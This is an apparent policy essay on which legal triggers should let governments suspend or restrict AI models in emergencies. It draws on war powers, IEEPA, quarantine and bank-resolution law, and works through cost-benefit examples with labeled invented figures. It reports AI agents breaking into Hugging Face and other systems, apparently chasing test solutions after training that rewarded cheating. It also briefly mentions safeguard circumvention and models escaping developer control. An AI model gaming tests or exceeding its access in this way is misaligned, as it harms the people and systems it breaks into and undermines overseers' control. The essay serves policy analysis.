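Even after OpenAI had identified the agents as its own, it wasn't clear why they had attacked. When it announced the incident on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said all the evidence suggested that they were looking for the test's solutions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the test was scored. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved, and that some of its training had rewarded cheating.

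What officials should order depends on which of these causes mattered most. If impossible tasks were the main cause, officials could let the model run on other work. If the training was the main cause, they might have to stop every model trained the same way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Officials would therefore usually have to issue the first order without knowing the cause.

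An AI emergency may also cause serious harm before anyone outside the developer sees a warning. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the first visible event might be patients arriving at hospitals. Armies can attack by surprise too, but rival governments watch for troop and ship movements, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could see the signs of late May. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a personal view, and one incident can't prove it. But the attack did limited damage mainly because the agents were looking for clues to a test, and a more capable model's first failure might do more harm.

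Some war powers, such as the wire power, expire within a set time after the war ends, but it is hard to name the day the Hugging Face emergency ended. The agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, but they were still breaking into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. OpenAI found another copy from the same model family on 29 July, and in August it discovered the June Medicare break-in. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including downloadable ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Nobody can surrender or sign a treaty on behalf of a model, so a legislature would have to choose some other end point, such as an independent check that every copy is secure and the fault repaired.

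### When war is the better comparison

Some AI emergencies would look much more like a war. In its technical report, OpenAI warns that hostile groups will adapt such agents for deliberate attacks. If a foreign intelligence service had sent the 700 agents into Hugging Face, the President could have used IEEPA to block the service's property and stop it from renting American servers. If the service had sent them into hospitals and patients had died, he might also have been able to confiscate its property.

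Military use also makes an AI emergency more like a war. American forces reportedly used Claude in strikes on Iran, and such use could make a data centre running a similar model a target. If a government had to defend that data centre, or needed its chips for the next operation, it would be in the kind of situation wartime powers were written for.

Rivalry between states makes it harder to stop a dangerous model. An American official who halts a training run has to consider whether a Chinese laboratory will continue its own. If she thinks the rival is close behind, she may prefer to compel a company to build a model faster. Triggers based on war or national defence suit that purpose well, which is a good reason not to rely on them to stop a dangerous model.

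An attack by a foreign government and an accident at an American company may look the same at first. On 16 July, Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and still could not say who was behind them. If an emergency power depends on what the attack is doing rather than on the attacker's nationality, the government can use it immediately instead of waiting until somebody identifies the attacker.

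### Quarantine and failing banks

Pandemic law deals more directly with harm that officials cannot yet see. Under section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, federal officials may detain a person travelling between states if they reasonably believe the person has a disease on a presidential list. They may do so even before the person is contagious if the disease would probably cause a public health emergency once it spread. OpenAI similarly locked away the weights and searched for remaining copies before it had finished investigating the cause.

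The comparison with quarantine is weaker on proof. Doctors can test a patient themselves, and they know from earlier patients how a disease usually develops. Officials have no comparable history for a new AI model, and they need its developer's help to test it. Quarantining a model also wouldn't contain copies that people have already downloaded.

Bank failures are closer to the Hugging Face case, because in both the danger is inside one company that knows more about it than the government does. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Treasury Secretary may have a large financial company taken over and wound up if it is "in default or in danger of default" and its collapse would seriously harm financial stability. The Federal Reserve's board and, in most cases, the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation must first recommend this, each by a two-thirds vote. If the company objects,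 a judge has 24 hours to rule, and the takeover goes ahead if the judge misses the deadline.

An AI version could allow a shutdown when a model was in danger of escaping its developer's control. On 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had evidence that might have met such a test. But there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping, whereas regulators can measure a bank's capital and compare it with that of banks that failed. Bank examiners also work inside the largest banks and can inspect the books before anything goes wrong, while the researchers who examined OpenAI's records arrived after the attack, at the company's invitation.

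## Comparing the triggers: speed, error, abuse and ending

In almost every case, including the steel mills and the two bills before Congress, the official who wants to act also decides whether the conditions for acting are met. British ministers have the least freedom, because their emergency regulations lapse after a week unless Parliament approves them.

| Case | Trigger | Who decides, and on what evidence | Foreign element | What it can limit | Time limit | Review |
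|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure (1952) | None that Congress had granted | President, citing the Korean War | No | Control of the mills | None | Supreme Court, which struck it down |
| Wire power (1942) | War or threat of war | President, by proclamation | Only the war or threat | Wire facilities, perhaps data centres | Six months after the war or threat ends | Courts; Congress, by a resolution of doubtful force |
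| IEEPA tariffs (2025) | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | President, by declaration | Yes | Dealings with foreigners, but not through tariffs | One year, renewable without limit | Courts, mostly on scope; Congress, subject to veto |
| Cloud rule (proposed 2024) | The 2015 emergency over hackers | Commerce Secretary, on evidence of hacking | Yes | Foreign customers' use of American servers | As for IEEPA | As for IEEPA |
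| Power equipment order (2026) | The 2026 emergency over grid equipment | Energy Secretary, on a finding of risk | Yes | Foreign-made grid equipment | As for IEEPA | As for IEEPA |
| Chip export controls (from 2022) | A listed chip, use or buyer | Commerce Department, by rule, list or letter | Yes, an export | Chip sales abroad | None | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| Letter to Anthropic (June 2026) | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce Secretary, on unpublished evidence | Yes | Foreigners' access to a model | None | Courts, on narrow grounds |
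| Voluntary review (June 2026) | Hacking ability above a secret threshold | NSA director, by classified test | No | Release, if the developer agrees | 30 days | None specified |
| Priority order threatened against Anthropic (February 2026) | A national defence need | President or a department, on its own judgement | No | Capacity left for other customers | None | Courts, though the finding is hard to challenge |
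| AI reporting order (2023) | A training run or cluster above a set size | Commerce Department, on companies' own figures | No | Nothing; it required reports | None | Courts |
| Rationing under H.R. 7688 (bill) | Emergency, scarcity and hardship | President, on his own findings | No | Distribution of chips | 545 days | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary, with no standard of proof | No | A large commercial AI system | None | Federal appeals court in Washington |
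| Nexperia order (2025) | A conceivable emergency that threatens supply | Dutch minister, on his own judgement | No | The company's assets and decisions | One year | Parliament, which he told two weeks later |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A measure the Commission considers necessary and appropriate | Commission, usually after tests or requests for documents | No | Availability of a model in the EU | None | EU courts |
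| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | Serious damage, under way or about to occur, and an urgent need | Ministers, who must describe the emergency | No | Almost any activity | Seven days, or 30 with Parliament's approval | Parliament and courts |

### How quickly officials can act

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic 24 hours after Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The Dutch minister took 12 days to act on the first reports about Nexperia. Neither action needed a declared emergency, though declaring one adds little delay because a President can sign the declaration the same day. Orders that depend on a purchase or a new rule take much longer. A cloud company can take 10 or 15 working days to respond to a priority order, and the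 draft cloud rule would have given providers at least 180 days to cut off a banned customer.

Officials usually lose more time finding out what happened than issuing orders, as in the nine days after the Hugging Face attack began and the 83 days after the Medicare break-in. A power to issue orders within an hour would have saved almost none of that time.

Speed matters less before a developer releases a model. Earlier drafts of President Trump's June order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model, compared with 30 in the final version, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The longer period would have given testers more time to find a flaw while few people could exploit it, but the developer could also have lost much of its lead over rivals.

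### False alarms and missed dangers

A narrow trigger leaves officials powerless in some real emergencies, as IEEPA would after an accident at a purely American company. A loose trigger makes false alarms more likely, and these hurt companies and their customers, as happened with Nvidia when officials stopped sales of its H20 chip and then reversed the decision.

The choice of trigger can also distort what officials look for. If the law lets them act only against a foreign threat, they have a reason to find one, whether the real problem is a flaw in Fable's safeguards or an attack on Hugging Face by agents nobody has yet identified.

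### When is an order worth its cost?

An order is worth issuing if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

probability of harm × size of harm × share prevented > cost of the order

In this example, which uses invented numbers, officials learn of a flaw in a popular model. There is a 2% chance that attackers will use the flaw to cause $20 billion of damage. Suspending the model costs its developer and users $10 million a day. An 18-day suspension gives the developer time to attempt a repair, which has a 60% chance of working. An indefinite suspension prevents only 90% of the expected harm, because somebody may already have stolen a copy. Its cost depends on how long it lasts, which is assumed here to be two years.

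| | 18-day suspension | Indefinite suspension lasting two years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 0.02 × $20 billion × 0.6 = $240 million | 0.02 × $20 billion × 0.9 = $360 million |
| Cost | 18 × $10 million = $180 million | 730 × $10 million = $7.3 billion |
| Worth issuing? | Yes | No |
| Lowest probability of harm that would justify it | 1.5% | About 41% |

The short order is worth issuing even though the model will probably do no harm. The indefinite order costs about 20 times as much as the harm it is likely to prevent. Suspending this model costs $10 million a day and, even with perfect timing, would prevent at most $360 million of expected harm, so no suspension longer than 36 days could be worth its cost.

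The short suspension also gives officials time to improve their evidence. Suppose the repair fails and the chance of harm is still 2%. Officials then use a test that detects 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If this model fails the test, the probability that it is dangerous rises to:

(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) = about 66%

That would justify the two-year suspension. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of safe models, the figure would be only 28%, and the suspension would still cost too much. A government therefore needs a very accurate test to keep a model off the market for years, but it can justify a brief first order on much weaker evidence.

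If officials issued 100 such 18-day orders, about 98 would be false alarms. All 100 together would cost $18 billion and prevent an expected $24 billion of damage, so the policy would still be worthwhile. But most of the developers would lose money over a danger that never materialised. Compensation would spread that loss more fairly and make officials think about the cost before signing.

The calculation works less well for catastrophes. If the possible damage were $10 trillion, a chance of about one in 1,200 would justify the two-year suspension, but nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. An official could justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster. The cost of a shutdown is also uncertain, because it would take the model away from people using it to defend hospitals and power stations.

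Lutnick's restrictions lasted 18 days, but he had imposed them "until further notice", so Anthropic and its customers had to plan for a much longer shutdown, and officials had no deadline for producing better evidence. Lutnick could have acted just as quickly, with less expected harm, by setting a fixed end date.

### Using a power for another purpose

The council of one American city declares a state of emergency at virtually every session, according to Mondaq's *The Local In The Global*. The city's charter normally requires two readings before a measure passes, and an emergency lets the council skip the second. It has used emergencies to help developers of market-rate apartments and to approve outdoor drinking areas. This can happen without a sinister motive, because a declaration is easier than the normal procedure and the council alone decides what counts as an emergency.

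Among the American powers over AI, the Defense Production Act (DPA) is probably the easiest to use for a purpose other than defence, because almost any large AI company does something relevant to national defence. Triggers that depend on events outside officials' control are the hardest to misuse. If officials can act only after deaths or a break-in, hospitals and victims will have evidence that a court can compare with the officials' account.

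Judges can limit the use of emergency powers, but the Supreme Court has not decided how closely they may examine a claimed emergency. Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring the case against Trump's IEEPA tariffs, calls this a crucial unresolved question in Reason's *My New Dispatch Article on the Tariff Decision, its Implications* (2026). He argues in Reason's *Rethinking Conservative Approaches to Executive Power* (2026) that courts should demand proof that an emergency exists. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) summarises a chapter in which Somin and fellow law professor Joshua Braver warn that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks". They want new legislation and judges who do not defer to the executive.

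The usual objection, that judges know less than officials about threats to national security, has some force for AI because the evidence may be both secret and highly technical. But a judge does not need to understand a model's weights to ask whether anyone tested it, whether weaker models could do the same thing, and why a smaller restriction would not work. Expecting to answer these questions in court might have led officials to put their evidence against Fable in writing.

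### Fifty-one emergencies still in force

Congress has tried once before to end emergencies whose causes had passed. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four still in force, including the bank emergency of 1933 and Truman's of 1950, as Little recounts for History.com. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976, but new ones have accumulated despite the Act's annual renewal requirement.

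EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, counted 51 emergencies in force on 5 November 2026. The center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* dates the oldest, over Iran, to 14 November 1979, nearly 47 years before that count. The center also says that declaring an emergency can give a President access to more than 130 statutory provisions, including powers over communications infrastructure and bank accounts.

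Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* records that Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by law on 10 April 2023, about three years after Trump declared it. Congress did so with the President's consent.

Several proposals would end an emergency unless Congress acted to extend it. The Brennan Center wants declarations to expire after 30 days without congressional approval. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin 2026) presents a stricter plan that Somin developed with Braver. A declaration would last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, and could continue only under a new law. Somin would also limit actions under IEEPA to 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them, and bar IEEPA sanctions against democratic allies. That bar would protect a Danish hospital that rents American servers from a ban aimed at hackers elsewhere.

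The idea has had support from both parties for years. The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* describes earlier bills with a 30-day limit, supported by the Republican senator Mike Lee, the Democrat Chris Murphy and the independent Bernie Sanders. In June 2023, Lee introduced another bill requiring congressional approval. Its supporters included the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and the Senate sent it to a committee.

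Under a 30-day limit, Obama's 2015 emergency over hackers, which the cloud rule relied on, would have ended that spring unless Congress had approved it. Without that approval, Trump in 2021 and Biden in 2023 would each have had to declare his own emergency and win a vote to keep it in force. The limit would also strengthen H.R. 7688, because a President could no longer ration chips under an old emergency that Congress had never approved. For the limit to work, Congress would have to bar Presidents from declaring the same emergency again on day 31.

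The main practical objection to requiring regular votes is that many long-running emergencies support sanctions that most members of Congress want to keep. If all 51 emergencies needed votes, some of these sanctions could lapse because of an unrelated dispute, as the DPA's powers did in 2025. Congress could renew all the emergencies in one bill, but members would then give each one little thought. It would be better to put long-term sanctions into ordinary laws and reserve emergency declarations for sudden events.

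Changing the National Emergencies Act would also leave many powers over AI unchanged. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat of a DPA order did not depend on a declared emergency, so neither plan would have affected them. Officials who could no longer rely on an old emergency would have more reason to use powers that don't require one.

Trump's tariffs show how easily a President can move from one law to another. Within hours of losing the IEEPA case, he imposed new tariffs under a trade law that limits them to 150 days. Richardson (2026) reports in *July 26, 2026* that when the limit expired on 24 July, he announced tariffs under another section of the same law. A law professor she quotes says these can be permanent. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* points out that the alternative tariff laws require findings and procedures that IEEPA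 does not, which makes the tariffs easier to contest. These requirements are an improvement, although importers still had to pay the tariffs.

An AI law should therefore limit how long officials can keep a model suspended, whichever power they use. Otherwise they could suspend it for 30 days as an emergency measure and then keep it suspended with an export letter.

Some of an order's effects may remain after it ends. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that government moves to restrict AI are often partly reversed, "but something usually sticks". Anthropic's promises to government testers after the June shutdown may be sensible, but the company made them while it was trying to get its products back on sale.

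### The case for each trigger

People who would confine these powers to war, or something close to it, want Congress to authorise any other use as the need arises. *President Biden's Defense Production Act power grab*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that Trump could have asked for authority over ventilators in the COVID-19 relief bills instead of using the DPA. Grabow's account of the DPA as a limited wartime tool that became a general economic power also supports this position. The argument is good for slow problems and for emergencies that Congress can see coming. But Congress passed its main COVID-19 relief law two weeks after Trump declared the emergency, which was unusually fast and would still be too slow for an AI model already breaking into hospital computer systems.

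The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* applies a similar argument to Biden's 2023 reporting order. It objects to the government using wartime powers to become a "gatekeeper for AI" when nobody has agreed what safe AI means. It also doubted that models were close to helping with weapons, noting that a prize was still on offer for an AI that could match a gold medallist at the Math Olympiad. The objection about who defines safety still stands, but the doubt about capabilities is outdated. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes AI as regularly making breakthroughs in mathematics and as superhuman at many aspects of cybersecurity.

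A declared emergency is public, so Congress and the courts know what to examine. They have much less to examine when the government uses a secret order or an unpublished letter. This argument for declarations is weaker because so many old emergencies are still in force. Quick expiry would end most of them, but a judge would still learn little from a declaration about whether a particular model was dangerous.

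Others would use existing powers now. The Institute for Law & AI notes that major legislation could be months or years away, and that official guidance already allows priority orders and allocations in response to cyberattacks and terrorism. It also considers federal funding conditions and consumer protection law promising tools. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

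Existing powers are well suited to that aim when the government and the company want the same thing. An agency buying a model can require better protection against theft in the contract, without claiming an emergency exists. These powers are much less suited to stopping a company's work. NDU Press (2025) observes that the DPA contains the kind of broad language that the Supreme Court has recently found unclear under the major questions doctrine. A President who used the DPA to order an unprecedented shutdown might lose in court, and the ruling could make the law less useful in the next emergency.

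A standing AI law could name the danger directly and apply the same test to every developer. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews models' security, with new emergency powers and proportionate remedies. He expects critics to say that companies or politicians would capture the agency, and answers that Congress could insulate it from such pressure better than officials were insulated in June 2026. That is plausible, but the agency would need its own technical staff to avoid depending on the companies it regulated.

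*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the tests in more detail. Government scientists and security agencies would write a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the safety levels of biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, so they might see warnings like those OpenAI missed in May and June.

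The weakness of a standing law is that officials could use it every day. If Congress set the hazard levels too low, or let an agency change them freely, developers could face permanent licensing without an emergency. AI hazards are also harder to classify than nuclear materials, because more training or different software can change what a model does.

### Stronger evidence for stronger orders

A law can set several triggers instead of one, so that officials can ask for records on a suspicion but need much more to close a model for months. With invented time limits, it might work like this:

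| Order | Evidence needed | Who must approve | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records and give officials access | Reasonable suspicion | One official | 30 days |
| Disable one capability or block some users | A credible report of a serious flaw | One official, with written reasons | 7 days |
| Suspend a model or training run | A repeated test or a real incident that points to serious harm | Two agencies, and a judge within 24 hours | 18 days |
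| Extend the suspension | Independent tests showing that the danger remains | The legislature | 90 days at a time |

On day 60 in Texas, an official could demand the developer's records as soon as a hospital reported a break-in. If the records matched the hospital's, two agencies could suspend the training run that evening and defend their decision before a judge the next day. By day 78 they would need a vote to keep the run suspended. By then the developer would have lost at most $86.4 million in rent, and everyone would have better evidence.

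Fist and colleagues propose a milder remedy than a shutdown for a danger that develops more slowly, AI systems that automate AI research. The government would define in advance when such research was likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move resources from the most dangerous projects to work that made further automation safer. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI research would do more good than harm, so they prefer measures that have few downsides if the danger proves unlikely. They also want to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, which the Kill Switch Act might do.

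Graduated triggers have weaknesses too. Officials could issue one seven-day order after another to avoid asking a judge, so the law would need to limit the total. They might also use the mildest orders too often, because each would be easy to justify. In some emergencies, mild orders would be useless. Suspending one capability for a week would not stop a developer who was about to publish the weights of a model that could help people make a biological weapon. In that case, officials would need the power to block publication immediately, with the judge and the legislature reviewing the decision afterwards.
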